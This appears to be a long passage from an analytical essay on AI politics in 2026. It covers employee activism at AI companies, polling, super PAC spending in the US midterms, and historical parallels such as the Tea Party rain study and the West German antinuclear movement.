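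*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. The timing supports the idea that employees caused the reversal, because Brockman wrote his message before the July hacking incident and before most of the bad publicity that Leading the Future received in the fall. He also referred directly to the effect on "people here". But candidates were already growing wary of the group, so Brockman may have had other reasons too.

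Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. The $25 million that Brockman withheld was more than 100 times what they gave. These employees had far more influence because OpenAI needed them than because they donated.

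Amodei describes the same kind of influence in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But this influence may not last, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them, and Anthropic said in September that AI already led more than a quarter of its research and development.

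On October 8, Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the trade-off such people face. Members of an organization can leave or complain, and if those who care most leave first, few remain to complain. Coxon reached a huge audience by leaving, but the employees who confronted Lehane could do so only because they had stayed. Bengio's advice makes the most sense for someone whose objections managers already ignore, or whose work mainly makes models more powerful. It may be a mistake for employees who could still block a bad decision.

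### How the public reads the warnings

A September 2026 poll found that 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Hashim and colleagues reported the result without naming the pollster or the sponsor, and "real dangers" could mean anything from fraud to extinction. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than a poll with a known sponsor and a published questionnaire would provide.

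People can believe the executives' warnings without trusting them to deal with the danger, just as a smoker could believe a tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes cause cancer and still not want him to write the health regulations. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

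Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position closer to Amodei's than to Coxon's.

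The warnings don't appear to have made many more people want a slowdown. The share of people who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same a few weeks after Coxon resigned as it had been in February. Insiders may instead have made people take the issue more seriously, or made politicians more willing to raise it, but a question about speed doesn't measure either.

### Marketing, capture and the excuse to continue

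Coxon anticipated the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising, and wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt". He also gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up equity is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. It is more reasonable to suspect executives with products to sell. But Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build is unlikely to be advertising.

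Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the replies from Anthropic's current staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation. The title of his article accuses Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. His reaction suggests that sincere warnings can make a company look worse than exaggerated ones, since an employee who believes the warning but keeps building AI has more to explain.

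David Sacks, the Trump adviser, argued that the companies wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their models scared them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they refused, he said, everyone would know they really wanted rules that favored them. He repeated the charge in November.

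The companies usually answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing although both would prefer to cooperate. The table gives invented scores for two companies, with company A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A law that took two points from any company that raced would make slowing down the better choice for both.

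Sacks's argument is somewhat persuasive here, because a company that truly feared its own technology should not value winning so highly. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down if the other did, but would still race if it expected the other to race. They would need a way to check on each other more than they would need penalties. Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking without an act of Congress, although competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

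The details of Amodei's plan also bear on the capture charge. Testing requirements can favor large companies, which can afford them. But a speed limit on the most advanced systems would restrict Anthropic more than a startup, since Anthropic is at or near the front. The limit could also protect Anthropic's lead if competitors had to obey it before they caught up. Settling the charge requires knowing which companies a law would cover and who would enforce it.

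The objection that warnings excuse further racing is harder to answer. Vice President Vance told developers that anyone building Frankenstein's monster should stop before asking for regulation. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can pull others toward better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In November he said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay was a concrete sacrifice by Anthropic but a very small change to the race that Coxon had described.

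### A public movement or a negotiation among elites

After the September warnings, much of the activity took place among companies and officials. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, and Yildirim reported that they were creating a body to set safety standards. OpenAI also backed two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits. These steps might reduce the risk, but none of them required volunteers. Barack Obama warned that voluntary standards from "a handful of tech companies" would not be enough.

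Public protest grew less visibly. Six weeks after Coxon's resignation, the October rally for an AI pause drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco, where the warnings should have been most familiar. A better measure would be how many people joined PauseAI or similar groups in the weeks before and after September 8, and how many were still active by the end of the year.

Insiders can also build a movement indirectly, by giving politicians a respectable reason to speak out. In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers said in September that the country must slow AI down, and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also credits money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees with helping safety groups compete in the midterms. That money gives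 AI safety advocates more power, but it makes them even more dependent on people who work for the companies they want to restrain.

The General Electric engineers strengthened a campaign that already had volunteers, a proposal and a date for the vote. The AI insiders of 2026 mostly addressed Congress, the White House and one another, and their requests reflected their own concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described voters who wanted a part in these decisions. Yet while OpenAI supported audits of advanced models, it also backed the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that aims to prevent local moratoriums on data centers. A Janesville resident could find that the companies had agreed to safer AI but were still opposing her before the zoning board.

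## What money and votes showed in the 2026 US midterms

People from OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that November, and groups that had spent money on AI politics began arguing about what part AI had played. Almost no voters had told pollsters that AI was their most important issue, so any effect it had on the result must have been less direct.

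### How a minor issue can matter in an election

Politicians may respond to an issue that few voters put first if they fear an opponent could use it against them. Few Americans choose a senator because of cryptocurrency, but in 2024 the crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Other legislators could see the risk of opposing the industry. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network on the AI industry's side, followed the same plan, and one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, had advised the crypto group Fairshake.

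Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, doubted that the AI groups cared much about any single seat. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, she said one junior member of Congress was unlikely to affect AI law much, but whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates. Brad Carson, who leads the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" turning up at their doorstep because they had raised AI as a subject.

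Donors can also give an issue political weight by paying for ads that hardly mention it. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their ads largely avoided AI. A candidate who wins with this help knows who paid for it and why, even if voters don't.

Finally, an issue can become part of a bigger grievance. Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, and in one ad he accused his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires" for a data center in northwest Ohio. A voter persuaded by this ad might well tell a pollster that she had voted on corruption or the cost of living. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the Democratic consultant Larry Huynh said the election was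 about "costs and corruption", because voters were paying higher electric bills while data center builders got tax breaks. AI also became part of broader worries about jobs. Younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, the Democratic communications adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting.

### Pledges, donations and spending

News reports about AI money often confuse what donors promised, what they gave and what the groups spent. Donors can withdraw a pledge, as Greg Brockman did with half of his. Super PACs have to tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what donations they receive and what they spend for or against each candidate. Political nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors.

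The table gives the best dated figures for the four main groups. The spending column leaves out staff, overheads and gifts to other organizations.

| Group | Pledged or announced | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million, August 2025 | Over $75 million by June 2026 | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | $50 million, early 2026 | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit, by November | $16.6 million by June |
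| Guardrails Alliance | — | $1.65 million in new donations, disclosed October 15 | $1.2 million by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million by mid-October, and $2.5 million for Senate ads | — | — |

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave the group $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. These four people supplied most of its money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported in June that the network had raised over $100 million, while Michigan Public had reported more than $75 million a few days earlier. The higher figure may include pledges.

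The network's main super PAC held $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It reported no new donations between July and September. A spokesman for Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving to it.

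Public First, a network that supports stricter safeguards, depends heavily on Anthropic and its staff. In February, the company announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and its total giving reached $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs.

Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But between April and June the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that supports Democrats. It could have met Anthropic's condition by using other donors' money. Even so, a large restricted gift helps with elections indirectly, because it can pay for lobbying and policy work, leaving more of the other donations for elections.

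Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together arrived later and spent less. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and mostly attacked candidates Leading the Future supported. Two Democratic strategists, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, led Tomorrow Together. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group ran ads about AI against House Republicans in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania, and then against Senators Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas.

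At the start of 2026, Carson expected the industry to have $100 million against his side's $50 million. But by November 6, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million, according to Gage. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cited a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats, from White's tracker. The trackers evidently don't count exactly the same groups and payments, so a gap of a few million dollars between the two sides would mean little, but the gap Gage found was $16.5 million.

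Gage's totals come from a tracker that the newsletter Transformer compiles from FEC records. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, so the newsletter's judgments about which side did well deserve more caution than the tracker's sums, which anyone can check against the filings.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future made him its first target and warned in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

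The two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, according to Sledge, and $21.3 million of it, about 42%, was spent for or against one candidate, Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Stan put Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Sledge's total leaves about $13 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, had also put nearly $2 million into ads for Bores through his own super PAC by June.

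Bores lost on June 23 to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, although Bores's allies in the AI world had spent considerably more than the industry had spent against him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Both candidates supported AI regulation, so the result is almost no evidence of whether voters wanted it.

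Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, thought the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Calvin's account is plausible, because an attack from an unpopular industry is useful to a little-known candidate. But millions of dollars in favorable ads also made Bores better known, and little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign. The result of a single race is not enough to separate these effects.

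If the industry wanted to frighten other candidates, it is even harder to tell whether it succeeded. The clearest sign would be a legislator deciding not to introduce a bill, which leaves no record. There is some evidence of defiance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against the super PACs' money and won his state Senate contest on the day Bores lost.

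Leading the Future became more cautious after New York. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, and even gave $200,000 in support of Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races, and suggested that they had realized how unpopular AI was. But supporting likely winners is also an ordinary way to buy goodwill. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes it as a way to reward allies and make a group's win rate look better.

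### What voters said had influenced them

Exit polls seemed to contradict earlier polls on how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In another NBC poll only weeks earlier, 3% had called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

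Both figures can be accurate, since voters could call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The exit poll would be much more informative if it were shown with the share of voters who called prices, corruption or President Trump a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

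The CBS exit polls are better evidence of whether data centers changed votes. Most voters who opposed having a data center in their community supported Democrats, which fits the idea that the issue helped the party. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for most of them the objection did not outweigh party loyalty.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) described a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races. When AP-NORC asked adults in September which party they trusted more on AI, the two were almost level. The campaign may have widened the gap, or voters may have seen a clear difference between the parties on data centers but not on AI in general. Climate Power, which released the battleground poll, campaigns on climate policy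 and had an interest in the result. People who have just voted for a party also tend to say they prefer it on particular issues, so some of the advantage may result from how they voted.

### What campaigns advertised

Professional campaigners clearly thought data centers were worth talking about. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about them by late September. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported over $45 million in ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate between January and August. About $22 million of that supported Republicans and $21 million supported Democrats.

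Total spending then rose to $173 million by October 31, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies had spent $140 million on ads against data centers. If these counts are comparable, spending nearly quadrupled in two months and the Democratic share rose from about half to about four-fifths. Different rules for what counts as a data center ad could change those proportions, but probably couldn't explain the whole shift.

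Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor. From 2020 to 2024, it found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued that these ads must work because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. The ads are decent evidence that campaigns believed the message worked, but campaigns also copy one another, and a message that tests well may change few votes once opponents answer it. "Tech accountability" is also broader than AI. One ad linked Nevada's Republican governor to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk.

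Other professionals disagreed. Reason cited a New York Post report in which operatives from both parties said messages against data centers were performing poorly. A post-election analysis on X found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggested that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats gained little by attacking them. Campaigns also buy the most ads in the closest races, where candidates can expect smaller margins whatever the ads are about, so the X analysis is no better evidence that the ads failed than Tech Oversight's count is that they worked.

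The behavior of Republican officeholders may be more revealing, because they had little reason to oppose their own president. Trump wrote in August that communities refusing data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Yet Husted sponsored a bill to stop companies from passing the cost of grid upgrades to households and small businesses, and Texas governor Greg Abbott became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo saw Abbott's shift, and a similar one by Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, as signs of public resistance, though he said he hadn't seen their private polling. Shapiro won another term, while Husted and Abbott lost.

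### Who won

Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. It spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Stan reported $4.8 million in spending, though Gage found only $3.2 million in FEC records. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Carson's network and its allies described the results as a crushing defeat for the industry.

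Public First's results suggest that party mattered far more than a group's position on AI. The safety network backed candidates from both parties. Four of its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had both written AI bills as state legislators. Of five Republicans it had backed at some stage, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Florida's 25th district was the only race where the industry's network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won.

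Gage reported that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed candidates 11 times in the general election, and the candidate lost every time. Both groups opposed Husted, so the 11 losses involve ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

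If each of the nine Republicans already had an 80% chance of losing and their races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose without the two groups' involvement would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%. But races in a wave are not independent, because the same national mood affects all of them. If that mood decided every race together, the chance would be 80%. A perfect record is therefore quite likely for any group that picks vulnerable Republicans in a good year for Democrats.

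The industry's poor record is equally weak evidence of a backlash. White calculated that crypto and AI super PACs together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money came from crypto groups in a single race, Husted's contest with Brown in Ohio, so the combined figure mostly reflects crypto's failure there.

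Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of voting records and public statements. Judging whether that hurt them requires a comparison with Republicans who survived in similar districts. If about 87% of the survivors were also boosters, being rated a booster would have no connection with losing. The early count also left out most of the Republican seats that Democrats eventually won.

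### Two readings of the election

Several accounts attributed the Democratic victory partly to public concern about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said anger over data centers had helped fuel it, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited Democrats' use of growing anxiety about AI and technology. Reason, which made the most developed case, argued that voters disliked data centers mainly because they feared higher electricity prices. Since the cost of living was voters' main concern, a poll that recorded that concern could also be reflecting opposition to data centers. Reason also argued that voters had punished the party of the only national politician who still praised data centers.

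Reason largely conceded a weakness in that argument. Trump and his party were unpopular on almost every subject, and Reason called it silly to attribute the Democrats' margins to any one issue. Voters angry about prices had many reasons besides data centers. South Carolina looks like the best example of a seat that AI decided, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that they had long considered out of reach.

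Hashim and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, by contrast, doubted that AI had decided many votes for Congress. Hashim's view is more persuasive because it runs against the interest of Transformer, which covers AI and relies on an AI safety funder. But Transformer also argued that AI had become more important politically. Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs after seeing them lose. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that voters in 2028 would judge whether politicians had managed to do anything about AI.

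The two readings differ less than their headlines suggest. AI gave Democrats a vivid example for an argument about prices and favors to the rich that they would have made anyway, and it drew a large amount of advertising in the final weeks. There is strong evidence that AI changed campaigns but no good estimate of how many votes it moved, and the number could be close to zero in most congressional races. Politicians may still act as if it were large, because they also have to guess at the causes of a landslide, and senators who saw Graham lose will react before research can explain why.

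### How rain helped measure the Tea Party's effect

A good estimate would compare places that differed in their exposure to AI politics but were otherwise alike. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues (2013) made such a comparison for the Tea Party, the conservative movement that arose in 2009 against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the country on April 15 of that year, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Republicans then won the 2010 midterms easily.

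Madestam and colleagues used rain to test whether the protests helped. They compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, which kept people at home, with dry counties that normally had a similar chance of rain in April. Whether it rained that day had nothing to do with a county's politics, so the rain made some rallies smaller roughly at random. Comparing places with large and small rallies directly would be misleading, because conservative places probably had larger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway.

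The effect per protester is the difference in later votes divided by the difference in attendance:

(*V*dry − *V*rainy) / (*P*dry − *P*rainy)

Here *V* is the average number of Republican votes and *P* is the average number of protesters. In an invented example with counties of equal size, dry rallies averaged 200 people and rainy ones 100. If Republicans later averaged 20,000 votes in the dry counties and 19,000 in the rainy ones, the result is 1,000 votes divided by 100 protesters, or ten votes per additional protester.

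Each additional protester led to an estimated seven to fourteen additional Republican votes. Counties with dry weather for the rallies also had stronger local Tea Party activity afterwards and more public support for the movement's views, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. These results suggest that the rallies persuaded people or recruited organizers, since the protesters' own votes could account for only a small part of the additional Republican votes.

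The method works only if rain on April 15 affected the 2010 vote solely through the rallies. As a check, the researchers looked at rain on other days, which did not have the same effect. The result is also safer to read as the effect of a more successful rally than of one more attendee. Good weather may also have brought more press coverage and improved the crowd's mood, and the formula counts all of that as the effect of attendance.

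### What a similar test for AI would need

Comparing places where it rained with places where it didn't probably couldn't show whether the 50 rallies for an AI pause on October 20, 2026 changed votes. If the other rallies were as small as San Francisco's, only about 1,200 people attended nationwide. Even if each attendee had moved fourteen votes, the total would be 16,800, or less than 0.02% of an electorate of 100 million, which is too small for any study to detect. The rallies also took place two weeks before the election, while the Tea Party had more than 18 months to build on its first big day of rallies.

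Advertising is a more promising subject because there was so much of it. American television markets follow county lines, so neighbors on opposite sides of a boundary can see very different ads. In 2018, the economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used this fact to study presidential elections. They found that ads changed the candidates' vote shares but had almost no effect on total turnout. A researcher could study the 2026 ads about data centers the same way. Suppose Democrats gained nine points since the previous election in counties that saw many such ads, and eight points in counties just across the market boundary. The ads could then explain one point of the gain.

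However, that one point might have little to do with AI. A market with many data center ads probably also had many Democratic ads about health care and Trump, and an ad like Brown's attacks corruption and billionaires as well as a data center. The researcher would have to compare neighboring markets that received the same amount of Democratic advertising but on different subjects. Records of which ads ran where would make this possible if there were enough such markets.

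A campaign group could get a clearer answer by running an experiment during the next election. It could randomly divide several hundred precincts into three groups, sending one a message about a candidate's position on AI, another a message about the same candidate's position on prices, and the third nothing. Precinct results would show whether the AI message moved votes, and whether it moved more than the price message did. Such an experiment would cost far less than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and that group ended the election with just over $20 million unspent.

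## Whether AI becomes a party issue

In Michigan's 2026 Senate race, Republican Mike Rogers wanted to slow AI down, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won, wanted to ban superintelligent AI. Competition like this is one of three ways a new issue can enter party politics.

Both main parties may compete to look strongest on AI, as they did on pollution in 1970. President Richard Nixon expected Senator Edmund Muskie, a leading environmentalist, to run against him in 1972. The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act in 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and Nixon signed the final law. Alternatively, one party may take over the cause, and the other party's voters may then oppose it. If every established party refuses to take it up, people who care about it may form a new party, as West Germans did over nuclear power.

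### How leaders divide voters who once agreed

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader that followers use to form an opinion. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have no settled view on most policies. They pick up political messages, reject those they recognize as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. The voters who follow politics most closely tend to agree when leaders of both parties agree, and they move furthest apart when those leaders disagree.

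The Vietnam War was one of Zaller's examples. In 1964, when most leading politicians supported the war, liberals who followed politics closely were more likely to support it than other liberals. By 1970 prominent liberals had turned against the war, and so had the liberals who followed politics most closely.

In Zaller's model, the chance that a message changes a person's mind is the chance that they hear it times the chance that they accept it once they do. Suppose everyone worries about AI until a Republican president calls the danger a hoax. The percentages in this table are invented.

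| Voter | Hears the message | Accepts it if heard | Stops worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican who follows politics | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Republican who doesn't | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Democrat who follows politics | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Democrat who doesn't | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The message divides Republicans and Democrats who follow politics by 36 points, but those who don't by only two. Democrats who don't follow politics accept the message more readily than those who do, perhaps because they don't know the claim is partisan.

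American opinion on climate change divided by party in roughly this way. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. Gallup polls compiled by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright show that in 1997 about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

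Republican politicians and conservative organizations had spent those years attacking climate science and climate treaties. But Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied news coverage and found that Republican voters' doubts followed statements by Democratic politicians more closely than statements by Republican ones. People can evidently respond to a leader they dislike by adopting the opposite view. A Democratic campaign to limit AI could therefore lose Republican voters even if no Republican leader spoke against it.

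### How West Germans built a party against nuclear power

In the early 1970s, every party in West Germany's parliament supported nuclear power. The state of Baden-Württemberg planned a plant at Wyhl, a village near the French border, and in January 1975, 55% of the village's voters agreed to sell the land for it. Nearby winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and ruin their grapes.

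On February 18, the day after work began, several hundred people occupied the site. Police drove them out with water cannon two days later, but on February 23 a crowd of about 28,000 gathered and protesters took the site back. They held it for most of the year, and the developer never built the plant. Koopmans and Duyvendak call the occupation the German movement's breakthrough in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*. French activists, whose movement was the Germans' model at the time, also took part.

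Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor, still wanted more reactors, and so did the conservative opposition. Opponents of nuclear power began running their own candidates in local and state elections, and in January 1980 they founded a national party, the Greens. Its founders included feminists, peace campaigners, former Marxists and conservative environmentalists. They agreed about reactors, but as a party they also needed positions on other issues. Herbert Gruhl, a prominent conservative among them, quit within about a year as the party moved left.

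The Greens won 1.5% of the national vote in 1980. In 1983, with huge crowds protesting plans to station new American missiles in West Germany, they won 5.6% and entered the Bundestag with 27 seats. The Social Democrats, now in opposition, had a rival for younger voters. In 1984 they came out against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. In the autumn of 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, their party congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years.

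In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a national government. They negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002, 27 years after the occupation at Wyhl. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Later that month, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. The last German reactors closed in April 2023.

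The Greens probably did more to close Germany's reactors than to stop new ones. Utilities began work on their last new reactors in 1982, before the party had any seats in the Bundestag. Lawsuits and protests had delayed projects by then, but costs had also risen and demand for electricity had grown less than planners expected.

### Why similar movements had different results

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the antinuclear movements of four democracies. He asked how easily new demands could enter each political system and how well each government could carry out its policies. The table simplifies his comparison.

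| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out policy | What opponents mainly did | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Worked through parties and a referendum | A limit on reactors and a date for closing them |
| United States | Yes | No | Lobbied, sued and used ballot measures | Delays and cancelled plants, but no national decision to stop |
| West Germany | No | No | Sued and occupied sites | Delays and a new party |
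| France | No | Yes | Marched and occupied sites | A program that went ahead almost as planned |

Sweden's Center Party opposed nuclear power, and its leader became prime minister in 1976, so Swedish opponents had an established party to vote for. West German opponents had no such party, but they could use the courts and the divisions between state and national governments, as Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes. Lawsuits did more to delay reactors than to stop them, and Kitschelt noted that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's license.

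He also considered whether France had protected its nuclear program because it lacked strong oil companies. West Germany and Sweden had weak energy industries too, yet both retreated from their nuclear plans.

His categories are debatable. In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi describes West Germany's formal institutions as fairly open, because of its federal system and strong courts, but says its authorities habitually shut challengers out. Sweden also got a Green party, in 1981, although its system was supposedly the most accommodating. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb criticizes scholars for repeatedly comparing the same four countries and leaving out public opinion and conflict among elites. In his own study of 18 countries, both factors helped determine how far governments cut their nuclear programs, as did political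 institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was.

Whether a movement succeeds may also affect public opinion. French opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by two points in 1978, but by 1987, after the government had built the plants, supporters led by three. In Italy, a 24-point lead for supporters became a 46-point lead for opponents as the nuclear program collapsed. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people who see no way to change something stop regarding it as a problem. Their evidence can't prove this, since it comes from only two polls in each of eight countries and Chernobyl happened between them, but the conclusion fits the truck driver who thought he could do nothing about AI.

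Chernobyl also affected politics differently across Western Europe, even though nobody could reliably say in the first weeks where the fallout would hit hardest. Protest surged in West Germany, where 80,000 people had marched against the Wackersdorf plant less than a month before the accident and a major party already supported them. It rose less in Switzerland. In France, where every major party supported nuclear power, few additional people joined protests. The Dutch government, facing an election, postponed its decision on new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. A serious AI accident might likewise become a lasting party issue only if a movement and a party were ready to take it up.

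The American political system helps some opponents of AI more than others. Kriesi argues that movements in countries like the United States can block things fairly easily but seldom get the government to do something new. Residents who oppose a data center only need to block a project, while AI safety advocates who want a national slowdown need Congress to pass a law and an agency to enforce it. The AI industry has a similar difficulty when it asks Congress to override state laws.

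American electoral rules also make a new party a poor option. West Germany gave any party that won at least 5% of the vote a proportional share of seats. An American party with 5.6% of the vote in every district would win no seats in the House of Representatives. American campaigners can instead use primary elections, where a determined faction can win an existing party's nomination.

### How far voters have already divided over AI

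In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

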